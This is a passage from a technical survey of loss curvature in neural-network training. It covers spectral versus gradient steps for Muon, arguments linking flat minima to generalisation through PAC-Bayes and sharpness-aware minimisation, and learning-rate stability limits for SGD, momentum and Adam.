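Many layers have inputs of low stable rank because activation functions such as ReLU never output negative numbers, so their outputs have a large mean, which creates a dominant direction. If a unit receives normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its ReLU output has mean s/√(2π) and mean square s²/2. If the matrix A holds the outputs of all units on n examples, and n is large, then ‖A‖_op²/n is at least the sum of the units' squared means, and ‖A‖_F²/n is the sum of their mean squares. The stable rank, ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖_op², is therefore at most about π at any width.

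The gradient's nuclear rank changes during training. Davis and Drusvyatskiy study a model that trains one layer on top of fixed random ReLU features, starting from zero weights. At the first step, the dominant input direction also dominates the gradient, so the nuclear rank is small. Gradient descent quickly removes the error in that direction, which leaves a gradient spread over many others. Under their assumptions, the nuclear rank then grows to a size proportional to the dimension d and stays that large for a number of steps proportional to d.

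Other activation functions can reverse the result. SwiGLU, which many language models use, multiplies two separate transformations of the input, so its outputs have a mean close to zero at initialisation. The stable rank then grows with width. When Davis and Drusvyatskiy replaced ReLU with SwiGLU in their random-feature experiment, the nuclear rank fell below the stable rank, and gradient descent was much faster than spectral descent.

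### A layerwise bound for deep networks

For a network with L layers, Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the loss Hessian satisfies

|δᵀHδ| ≤ C_F · Σ ‖U_ℓA_ℓ‖_F² + C_op · Σ ‖U_ℓ‖_op²,

where U_ℓ is the change in the weights of layer ℓ and A_ℓ holds that layer's inputs. The constants C_F and C_op depend on the depth, the operator norms of the weights, and limits on the slopes and curvature of the activation functions and the outer loss. They do not depend on the width. The network can be fully connected, convolutional or a transformer, but its activation functions must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

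The inequality leads to the same rule for each layer. C_F multiplies both versions of the curvature term, so it cancels in the ratio of the two guarantees. The C_op term does not cancel, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that it never reverses the comparison when the nuclear rank is at least the stable rank.

The bound can still be enormous as an absolute limit on curvature. For the ten-weight chain with every weight equal to 1 and target 1, the published formulas give C_F = 2 · 3¹⁰ = 118,098 and C_op = 2⁹ = 512. The bound on sharpness is therefore about 119,000, but the true value is 10. The bound still grows exponentially with depth, as the loose Euclidean bounds did, and step sizes calculated from these constants would be far too small to use.

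The inequality also applies only at the current weights. The comparison of full steps omits the third-order and higher terms of the Taylor expansion, so, unlike the single-layer result, it does not prove that either step lowers the loss.

### Measurements in language models

Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured both ranks while training a NanoGPT language model with Muon. The stable rank of the activations inside the feed-forward layers stayed far below its maximum possible value of 3,072 throughout the run. The normalised inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers also had low stable rank, while the gradients of most of these layers' weights had high nuclear rank. The rule therefore favours spectral steps for the weights inside the transformer blocks, where practitioners already use Muon.

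The rule is less informative about the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. Its inputs had a stable rank of about 26, and the nuclear rank of its gradient rose from roughly 100 to 400. These values make the guaranteed drop about 4 to 15 times larger for the spectral step, yet switching this matrix to Muon-style updates barely changed the training curves. This may be because the embedding normally uses an Adam-style optimiser, whereas the rule compares spectral steps with plain gradient descent.

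Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite results from another group that offer some support for the role of the activation function. In a 160-million-parameter model, using Muon only for the output matrices of the feed-forward layers gave 62 per cent of the improvement from using it for all attention and feed-forward weights. With gated activations such as SwiGLU, the share was 27 per cent. This fits the prediction that gating raises the stable rank of those matrices' inputs, but the total improvement was about the same with and without gating.

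### Tests on Muon and similar optimisers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, directly measured curvature in a language model with 124 million parameters, at points where the Muon and Adam runs had reached the same validation loss. The slope terms of the Taylor expansion and the Euclidean lengths of the updates were similar, but the curvature along Adam's updates was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. Muon's steps therefore lowered the loss more. The Hessian's spectral norm does not capture this difference, because it depends only on the weights, not on the step's direction.

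Naganuma and colleagues tested how to choose between spectral steps and steps that use only the sign of each gradient entry. The rank rule cannot be used to make this choice because it contains no curvature constant for sign steps. They scored each direction by the squared slope along it divided by the curvature along it. This ratio is proportional to the largest drop that a step in that direction can achieve on a quadratic. In a controlled experiment, this score picked the better step in all seven settings, while a score that used only the gradient's norms picked the worse one.

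They then used the curvature score to choose the type of update for the embedding and output layers of a 31-million-parameter language model during training. With momentum, this gave a validation loss of 4.955, compared with 5.084 for a standard fixed assignment. But a follow-up with five random seeds showed no benefit over the best fixed assignment, so measuring curvature during training may add little if the initial choice is good.

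Muon also differs from the spectral step in the theory. It combines recent gradients into a momentum matrix, then approximates that matrix's polar factor with a few matrix multiplications. The length of its step depends on the learning rate but not on the size of the gradient. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) explains that penalising the squared operator norm leads instead to a step whose length is proportional to the gradient's nuclear norm, so it shrinks as the gradient does. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) also distinguishes Muon's update from the method its theory covers.

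This difference can prevent convergence. Gonon, Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics*, analyse the loss ½‖W‖_F², whose minimum is at zero. With an exact polar factor and a fixed learning rate of 0.1, every singular value moves by 0.1 per step. One that starts at 1.05 reaches 0.05 after ten steps, and the corresponding component of W then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. The learning rate must therefore shrink towards zero for the method to converge from a typical starting point. Gradient descent with learning rate 1 reaches the minimum in one step.

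On the same kind of loss, random errors in the polar factor can help by moving the weights out of this cycle. Most proofs treat such errors only as harmful or leave them out. *Spectral Allocation* (2026), for example, proves convergence for an idealised variant of Muon, but the proof does not cover the approximations the deployed algorithm uses.

Gonon and colleagues also question whether comparing single steps can predict which method trains faster. They construct quadratic losses on which the polar step always lowers the loss more than the gradient step, even when each has its best length. Yet gradient descent is much faster over the whole run. A step that lowers the loss more can leave the weights where further progress is slow, and neither the nuclear rank nor the stable rank measures this.

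Changing the norm does not avoid the edge of stability. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the finding of Cohen and colleagues to methods that include spectral descent, measuring curvature in the norm that matches the step. The descent lemma in that norm therefore has the same gap as the Euclidean version.

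## The case that flat minima generalise

Curvature may also matter for a reason unrelated to training speed. A network generalises if it performs well on new data as well as on its training examples, and many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better than sharp ones. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) give the usual intuition, that the loss on new data is like a randomly perturbed copy of the training loss. Suppose the copy's minimum lies 0.1 away along the top eigenvector. A network at the training minimum then has a loss on new data about ½S · 0.1² above the copy's minimum, where S is the sharpness. This difference is 0.01 for S = 2 and 0.5 for S = 100.

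A proper argument needs a different starting point, because the example assumes that the shift is equally large at flat and sharp minima, which is doubtful. If the slope of the new-data loss at the training minimum is d, the minimum shifts by about d/S, and the extra loss is d²/(2S), which is smaller when the minimum is sharper.

### Description length and large batches

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based their argument on the precision of the weights in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and expanded it in a longer paper in 1997. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights coarsely does not raise the error much, so fewer bits are enough to describe the network. By the minimum description length principle, a network with a short description is less likely to have overfitted.

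Suppose a network has 1,000 weights between −8 and 8. If the error stays low when every weight is off by up to ½, then 16 evenly spaced values per weight are enough, so each weight takes 4 bits and the network takes 4,000. If the tolerance is only 1/128, each weight needs 1,024 values, and the total is 10,000 bits.

A counting argument connects bits to new data. Only 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits, so it is unlikely that any of them looks much better on the training set than it really is. If the rounding scheme is fixed before training on n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most

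√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for all 2ᵇ networks. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 17 percentage points for 4,000 bits and 26 for 10,000.

The number of bits depends on the whole Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal with entries hᵢ, moving each weight by Δᵢ raises the loss by ½Σhᵢ Δᵢ². For a given rise, the box of tolerated weights has the largest volume when all the terms are equal, so Δᵢ is proportional to 1/√hᵢ. Making one entry four times as large halves that weight's tolerance and adds one bit. Raising a single eigenvalue from 0.01 to 100 therefore adds fewer than 7 bits, although it may multiply the spectral norm by 10,000.

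Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that minimises the training loss plus an estimate of the number of bits. They tested it on a noisy task with 200 training points, where the best possible classifier misclassifies 9.27 per cent of new points. Over ten runs, the error rate exceeded this minimum by an average of 1.2 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.08 with the new algorithm. The task suited the algorithm, because a single hidden unit is enough to solve it and the algorithm switched off the others. The algorithm also beat three other methods at predicting the German stock market, by up to 63 per cent on a score based on correctly predicted changes, but none of these test sets had more than 100 examples.

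The idea drew much more attention after Keskar and colleagues linked it to batch size in 2017. They observed that larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and error on new data, as *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Later work found that sharpness also varies with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. These observations fit the flat-minima hypothesis, but they do not show that sharpness causes the higher error, since a larger batch also makes gradients less noisy and usually means fewer training steps.

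### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the count of bits with random noise. Let θ be the trained weights, and add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of them. In the Taylor expansion of the loss, the slope term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. In the curvature term, the products of noise in two different weights also average to zero, and each squared noise term averages to σ². This leaves

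average loss with noise ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² · tr(H),

where tr(H) is the trace of the loss Hessian. At a flat minimum, the noise therefore does little harm.

The theory also needs a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data. A natural choice is the same Gaussian noise around the starting weights θ₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance between θ and θ₀. For a loss between 0 and 1, one version of the PAC-Bayes theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the noisy network's average loss on new data is at most

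2 · [average training loss with noise + (D²/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ))/n].

More noise raises the first term but lowers the distance penalty. The best compromise is σ² = D/√(n · tr(H)), at which the two costs add up to

D · √(tr(H)/n).

(Strictly, σ must be chosen before training, but allowing for a grid of possible values adds only a small logarithmic term.)

The Hessian of the 100-million-parameter network from the first section has a spectral norm of 100 and a trace of about 1,100. If D = 1, n = 50,000 and the training loss is zero, the penalty is 0.15, and the noisy network's loss on new data is at most about 0.30.

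### The trace and the spectral norm

The argument uses the trace of the Hessian, which depends on every eigenvalue. A bound on the spectral norm alone is enough to apply it, because the trace is at most the number of parameters times the norm. In the example, however, replacing the trace of 1,100 with this product of 10 billion raises the penalty from 0.15 to 447, which makes the result useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

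Real networks show a similar gap. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) measured a largest eigenvalue of 10.61 and a trace of 4,898 in a language model with 23.9 million non-embedding parameters. Multiplying the eigenvalue by the number of parameters gives about 254 million, which is about 50,000 times the trace.

When the network fits every example exactly, the model-curvature term is zero, so the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. With 50,000 examples and ten outputs, one can multiply the norm by 500,000 instead of 100 million, but the result is usually still far too large.

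A measured trace gives a useful number but leaves the proof incomplete. A spectral-norm bound can complete it, though the number it gives is usually useless. In the example, the best σ is only 0.012, but with 100 million weights the noise vector has a length of about 116, compared with a distance of 1 between the starting and trained weights. A trace measured at θ is a poor guide to the loss that far away. But if the spectral norm is at most M everywhere the noise can reach, the average rise in loss is at most ½σ²M times the number of parameters, with no approximation.

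The bound also covers only the noisy network. Extending it to the trained network requires showing that removing the noise does not raise the loss on new data.

### A bound for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning suits this approach because the pretrained weights are a good starting point and the distance from them is small. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, let the noise differ between layers and directions. Let v be the change in one layer's weights during fine-tuning, and H⁺ the loss Hessian for that layer with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Apart from a remainder and a factor slightly above 1 on the training loss, their bound on the generalisation gap is the sum over layers of

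√(C · max vᵀH⁺v / n),

where C is the largest possible loss and the maximum is over examples. The quadratic form vᵀH⁺v can be far smaller than the trace times ‖v‖², because it includes only the curvature along the direction in which the weights moved.

It comes from choosing the covariance Σ of the noise to minimise

tr(ΣH⁺) + vᵀΣ⁻¹v/n.

The lowest value, 2√(vᵀH⁺v/n), requires noise concentrated along v. This step is questionable because the reference distribution must not depend on the training data, but v is known only after fine-tuning. Ju and colleagues state that the best covariance does not change with the randomness of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with its dependence on v. A weaker version of their result, which uses the trace and a preset limit on ‖v‖, avoids this problem because it can be derived using equal noise in every direction.

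They calculated the bound for the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model BERT-Base. The last column of the table gives the cross-entropy of a classifier that assigns equal probability to every class.

| Task | Model | Reported bound | Curvature part, without C | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet-50 | 2.26 | 0.085 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-50 | 7.23 | 0.107 | 4.61 |
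| MRPC (do two sentences match?) | BERT-Base | 3.83 | 0.142 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative?) | BERT-Base | 9.71 | 0.027 | 0.69 |

These values are far smaller than six earlier bounds, which ranged from 1.6 million to 2 × 10⁶⁹ for the same CIFAR-10 model. But if the loss is cross-entropy, three of the four still exceed the loss from guessing, and the first is barely below it. The task with the largest bound also has the smallest curvature part, so C and the remainder must account for much of the reported values. Ju and colleagues took the maximum over the test data as well as the training data, so these values could not have been computed before seeing the test set. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, but ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which is not smooth.

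They checked the noise formula separately by adding noise to two image classifiers. For ResNet-18, the predicted rise in loss was 1.07 at σ = 0.01 and 4.27 at σ = 0.02, and the measured rises were 0.86 and 4.43. For ResNet-50, the prediction also quadrupled, from 1.24 to 4.97, but the measured rise grew thirteenfold, from 0.39 to 5.03, so the higher-order terms are not negligible. The published formula also omits the factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion. If the calculation omitted it too, the true second-order predictions are half as large and the agreement at σ = 0.02 is a coincidence.

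### From weights to inputs

Ma and Ying proposed another argument in 2021, based on the network's first layer rather than on a count of bits or on noise. This layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a small change in W has an effect similar to that of a small change in x. If curvature in the weights is low, the output should change slowly with the input.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, restate the proof. Let J be the derivative of the output with respect to the product Wx. By the chain rule, the derivative in W has Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F · ‖x‖, and the derivative in x is JW. Therefore

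‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖_F.

For squared loss and a network that fits every example exactly, the trace of the loss Hessian is the average of ‖∇_θ f‖² over the examples, where θ includes all the weights. The average of ‖∇ₓf‖² is then at most

(‖W‖²/min ‖x‖²) · tr(H).

The two-weight network shows how much the factor in front matters. With input 1 and ab = 1, the output's slope in the input is always 1. The bound on the squared slope is a²(a² + b²), which is 2 at (1, 1), about 10,000 at (10, 0.1) and 1.0001 at (0.1, 10). The last two points are equally sharp, but the bound is loose at the first and almost exact at the second. Chen and colleagues criticise the original inequality for the same reason, arguing that the factor varies too much between networks for the inequality by itself to explain the correlation Ma and Ying observed between sharpness and sensitivity.

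Their refinement adds up the output's sensitivity to the input of every linear layer, and bounds the total by the square root of the trace times a factor that includes all the layers' weights. The bound also averages over the inputs instead of using the smallest one. In experiments with several types of network, including a vision transformer, it consistently rose with the sensitivity. The bound can still be loose when the weights are unbalanced. With weights (1, 1), the total sensitivity and the bound are both 2, but with (10, 0.1) the total falls to 1.1 while the bound rises to 100.

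Low sensitivity helps on new data only if the new inputs lie close to training inputs with similar targets. The inequality limits the slope at the training inputs, but the slope can be much larger between them. Chen and colleagues therefore present sharpness as a measure of how strongly a network compresses its inputs. They consider this link more consistent than the one between sharpness and generalisation.

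### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima generalise better, an optimiser should look for them. Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 to do this. It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the exact maximum is too expensive, so SAM approximates the loss by a straight line, whose highest point lies in the direction of the gradient. Each step has three parts:

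1. Compute the gradient g and move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Return to θ and take a descent step with the second gradient.

Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the compute needed for training. To first order in ρ, SAM minimises L + ρ‖g‖. At an exact minimum g is zero, and the highest loss within distance ρ exceeds L by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Minimising the full maximum therefore penalises that eigenvalue, but the curvature that SAM lowers in practice depends on the batch size. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) cite theory in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that links full-batch SAM to the largest eigenvalue and SAM with one example per batch to the trace. The reason is clearest when a model with one output fits the data exactly. Each example's Hessian then has a single nonzero eigenvalue,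 which equals its trace, and averaging these traces gives the trace of the full Hessian.

SAM changes which minimum a run reaches, even among minima that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b², but near the curve ab = 1, SAM with very small steps shrinks it at a relative rate of about 2ρ². A run near (10, 0.1) therefore drifts towards the much flatter minimum at (1, 1).

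SAM first succeeded mainly in image classification, where it improved accuracy on new data. Researchers then extended it to transfer learning and to training on data from several domains. These gains are the best practical argument for seeking flat minima, although they could partly come from other effects of SAM's uphill step.

### Sharpness-aware training of language models

The benefits of plain SAM did not carry over to language-model pretraining. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers with SAM and with AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most language models. The table shows results for the model with 23.9 million parameters.

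| Method | Loss on new text | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM reached by far the lowest sharpness and the worst loss. Singh and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss Hessian H into a Gauss–Newton term and a model-curvature term. The gradient of SAM's penalty ρ‖g‖ is ρHg/‖g‖, so it has a part from each term. The two parts were similar in size in image classifiers, but the Gauss–Newton part dominated in language models. A network can shrink the Gauss–Newton term by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are correct.

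Functional-SAM removes this shortcut by using the uphill weights only for the derivatives of the model's outputs, and the original weights for the slope of the outer loss. Preconditioning rescales the uphill step as Adam would. Together they gave the lowest loss at every model size tested. At the largest size, 1.2 billion parameters, the loss was 2.61, against 2.63 for AdamW. However, the comparison used equal numbers of steps, and the new method computes twice as many gradients per step as AdamW. Training also used each piece of text only once, so the models had little chance to overfit, and the gain probably comes more from better training than from a smaller generalisation gap.

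Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, combine SAM with Muon and replace SAM's first gradient with the momentum matrix that Muon already stores, so each step needs one gradient instead of two. They report better final results than plain Muon on three image datasets and on a language model with 124 million parameters. Their convergence theorem shows that the gradient becomes small, but not that the solution is flat. It sets ρ to T^(−3/4) for a run of T steps, so the search for flat regions becomes negligible as T grows.

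Deng and colleagues adapted SAM to low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a weight matrix and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Perturbing B and A separately would make the result depend on how the product is divided between them, which is the same problem as in the two-weight network. Their method therefore approximates the worst perturbation of the full matrix and applies it through B alone. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, this raised the average score of RoBERTa-large by 1.0 per cent over ordinary low-rank fine-tuning.

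The strongest recent results concern changes to the weights after pretraining. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so low curvature along Δ should preserve what the model has learned. Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. The curvature along Δ was lower after SAM, and ½ΔᵀHΔ usually overestimated the rise in pretraining loss.

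They also applied SAM to a model with a billion parameters, during a short final phase of its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, its average benchmark score was 42.9, slightly below the 43.2 achieved with the standard recipe. But it lost 31 per cent less performance after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35 per cent less after instruction tuning. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a fourth dataset, on music. The SAM model also lost 40 per cent less performance when its weights were rounded to 4 bits, which is consistent with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's premise that flatter minima should need less precise weights. They concluded that such a network also performs better on new data, but the SAM model did not do so before its weights were changed by fine-tuning or rounding.

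## Which curvature limits the learning rate in practice

The descent lemma limits the learning rate η to 2/Λ, where Λ bounds the curvature in every direction. For full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, or sharpness, is the right quantity to watch because it tends to settle near 2/η. But most practical training uses random batches, momentum and Adam, and each of these changes which curvature matters. Cohen and colleagues limited their claim that the 2/η rule is precise to the full-batch case, and noted that small batches lead to lower sharpness.

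### Random batches

Suppose a model has two weights and two training examples, and each example's loss depends on a different weight, with curvature 200 in that weight. The average loss has curvature 100 in both weights, so its sharpness is 100 and full-batch gradient descent is stable for η below 0.02. With batches of one example, each step changes a single weight and multiplies its distance from the minimum by 1 − 200η, so training is stable only for η below 0.01. At η = 0.015 this factor is −2 and training diverges, although full-batch gradient descent halves both distances at every step.

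Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a measure that detects this. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and the Hessian of the loss on a batch B. Batch sharpness is the average, over random batches, of

g_BᵀH_B g_B / ‖g_B‖².

Each term is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. It is 200 for both batches in the example, which gives the correct limit of 2/200 = 0.01. To second order, a step raises the loss on its own batch when this curvature exceeds 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that, on a quadratic model, the batch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η. This can happen while the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η.

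SGD can be unstable even when batch sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because batch sharpness doesn't always reflect variation between batches. In a model with one weight, all gradients lie along the same line, so batch sharpness equals full-batch sharpness however much the batches differ. But the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if η is below 2a/(a² + σ²), where a and σ² are the mean and variance of the batches' curvatures. If half the batches have curvature 50 and half have 150, this limit is 0.016, while 2 divided by the batch sharpness is 0.02.

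In networks trained with small batches, full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the gap from the self-stabilisation model of Damian and colleagues. In that model, the forces that raise and lower the sharpness, of strengths α and β, balance when the average squared oscillation along the top eigenvector is 2α/β. Batch noise adds η²s² to the squared oscillation at every step, where s² is the variance of the batch gradient along the top eigenvector. The oscillation can stay at its balance value only if it would otherwise shrink, which requires the sharpness to be below 2/η by about

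ηβs²/(4α).

If η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, the average squared oscillation is 0.0001. With s² = 0.04, the noise adds 0.000004, or 4 per cent, to the squared oscillation at each step. To cancel this, the oscillation must shrink by 2 per cent per step, which it does when the sharpness is 198 instead of 200.

Liao and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and η = 0.01, so 2/η = 200. A fully connected tanh network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 with full-batch training but only 131 with batches of 50. With batches of 50, 2/η is therefore a fair estimate of the sharpness of the full-batch loss for the tanh network but a poor one for the convolutional network.

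The theory predicts that doubling the batch size halves the gap. In the fully connected network, the fitted gap fell by a factor of 2.4. The gap's predicted absolute size is harder to check because it is sensitive to how one measures α, so Liao and colleagues mainly compared relative sizes across batches.

### Momentum can raise or lower the limit

Gradient descent with momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients, in which each gradient's weight is multiplied by β₁ at each step. With full batches, momentum raises the stability limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β₁)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect with small batches. Batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β₁)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β₁)/η for large ones. For η = 0.004 and β₁ = 0.9, these levels are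 50 and 950, compared with 500 without momentum. On a subset of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the small-batch regime covered batches of at most 16 images. According to the paper, much practical CIFAR-10 training falls between the two regimes.

For a model with one weight, they derive the largest stable learning rate exactly:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β₁)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β₁)),

where a and σ² are again the mean and variance of the batch curvature. With a = 100 and no variation between batches, raising β₁ from 0 to 0.9 raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.038. With σ = 100, the same change lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0019. Momentum damps a regular oscillation because successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel in the running sum. Random variation does not cancel in this way, and each gradient goes on to contribute 1/(1 − β₁) times its own size, which is ten times at β₁ = 0.9.

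A plateau alone does not show that training is close to instability, so Andreyev and colleagues changed one setting in the middle of a run with batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β₁ = 0.9. Raising β₁ to 0.95, raising η to 0.0067, and reducing the batch size each made the loss jump before training settled again. The batch-size change is the most informative because it leaves the full-batch loss and its Hessian unchanged, so a limit on full-batch sharpness cannot explain the jump.

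With small batches, momentum affects stability roughly as raising the learning rate to η/(1 − β₁) would. At batch size 4, a run with η = 0.001 and β₁ = 0.9 reached about the same full-batch sharpness as a run with η = 0.01 and no momentum, although their weights followed different paths. The experiments covered CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an image dataset of house numbers, with networks no larger than ResNet-18. The theorem linking batch sharpness to divergence does not yet cover training with momentum.

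### The threshold for Adam

Adam keeps a running average of the gradients instead of a sum, and divides each entry by an estimate of its recent size. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With γ for the strength of the decay and P for the diagonal matrix of size estimates, one step is

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, then θ → (1 − ηγ)θ − ηP⁻¹m.

The stability threshold is the curvature at which an oscillation keeps a constant size. Suppose the loss is quadratic and P is fixed. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector of the preconditioned Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), in the rescaled coordinates, and let λ be its eigenvalue. If x changes sign at every step, the gradient λx does too. The running average gives the latest gradient weight 1 − β₁, the one before it weight β₁(1 − β₁) with the opposite sign, and so on. These contributions add up to (1 −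 β₁)/(1 + β₁) times the latest gradient. The step therefore takes x to −x when

−x = (1 − ηγ)x − ηλx(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁),

and solving for λ gives

λ = (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

Kalra and colleagues derive the same threshold from the general stability conditions for such recursions, assuming that P changes slowly. With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, the threshold is 38/η. Typical weight decay hardly changes it. For η = 0.001, a weight decay of γ = 0.1 lowers the threshold from 38,000 to 37,998.

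The full-batch momentum limit above is only 3.8/η at β₁ = 0.9, a tenth of Adam's 38/η. Momentum uses a running sum of gradients and Adam uses a running average. The sum is 1/(1 − β₁) times as large, so the same η gives momentum a larger step. Converting the small-batch level for momentum in the same way gives 2/η, one nineteenth of 38/η. If Adam responds to batch noise as plain momentum does, 38/η is much too high a limit for small batches. Andreyev and colleagues leave Adam to future work.

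Rescaling also makes the ordinary Hessian a less reliable guide to the learning rate limit. Suppose two weights have curvatures 100 and 1, and Adam's size estimates for them are 10 and 0.1. Dividing each curvature by its size estimate gives 10 in both cases, so both weights limit the learning rate equally. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its threshold. Dividing a bound on the ordinary Hessian by the smallest entry of P still gives a bound on the preconditioned Hessian, but the result can be very large. If that entry is 10⁻⁸, a bound of 100 becomes 10¹⁰.

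Training destabilises some time after sharpness crosses the threshold. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) analyses this delay when sharpness rises slowly. At β₁ = 0.9, small oscillations shrink by about 5 per cent per step over almost the whole range below the threshold, so they are tiny when sharpness crosses it and need time to regrow. The theory predicts that they regain their original size only when sharpness is 8 per cent above the threshold if it started at half the threshold, or 12 per cent above if it started at a tenth. The dynamics of a network with controlled sharpness matched this theory, and noise removed the dependence on the starting point.

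### Curvature along the step

An optimiser moves in one direction at a time, and that direction need not be the sharpest. Kalra and colleagues therefore measure how far the loss allows a step to go. Given an update direction, the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the step raises the loss, and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c. A line search finds it without computing any derivatives:

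1. Starting from a guess, double or halve the learning rate until the loss after the step crosses its current value. This traps η_c between two numbers that differ by a factor of 2.
2. Halve that interval about four times, each time keeping the half that contains η_c.

Each trial takes one forward pass to evaluate the loss. Because η_c changes slowly, the previous estimate is a good starting guess for the next search, which takes about five or six passes in total.

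If the loss is quadratic along the step, critical sharpness equals directional sharpness. Directional sharpness never exceeds the sharpness for gradient descent, or the preconditioned sharpness for an adaptive method without momentum. The preconditioned bound holds only approximately for Adam, because its step also includes gradients from earlier steps.

On a non-quadratic loss, critical sharpness can exceed the largest eigenvalue. This happens in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² at a = b = 1/√2, where the loss is 0.125. The table compares three ways to choose a learning rate at this point. The proved bound is the smoothness constant 3R² + 1 for weights of size at most R = 1.

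| Curvature | Value | Learning rate (2/value) | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | 4 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| Sharpness at the current point | 0.5 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Critical sharpness | 1.37 | 1.46 | 0.125 |

The proved bound gives a safe step, but a step almost three times as long would also be safe. The measured sharpness is exact only at the current point, and curvature rises along the step. Treating that measurement as a bound for the whole step leads to a step that makes the loss 49 times as large. The line search finds the actual limit by evaluating the loss at the end of the step, but the result applies only to that direction, that starting point and the data used in the evaluation.

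The usual learning-rate limit, 2 divided by the sharpness, can also be far too low. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate reached 20 times this limit while sharpness was falling early in training. They found similarly large critical learning rates while sharpness was rising. They trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.03. With full batches, the sharpness rose steadily from the start, but directional and critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η. Before the jump, the gradient had only a small component along the top eigenvector, so the highest curvature had little effect on the step.

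### Measurements in language models

Kalra and colleagues then trained transformers of about 100 million parameters with AdamW, using roughly a million tokens per step. The learning rate rose during warm-up, stayed constant for most of the run and then decayed. The preconditioned sharpness moved with the threshold, (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). It fell during warm-up, stayed near the threshold during the constant phase and rose again during the decay. Critical sharpness showed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level, as expected if the steps also contain flatter directions.

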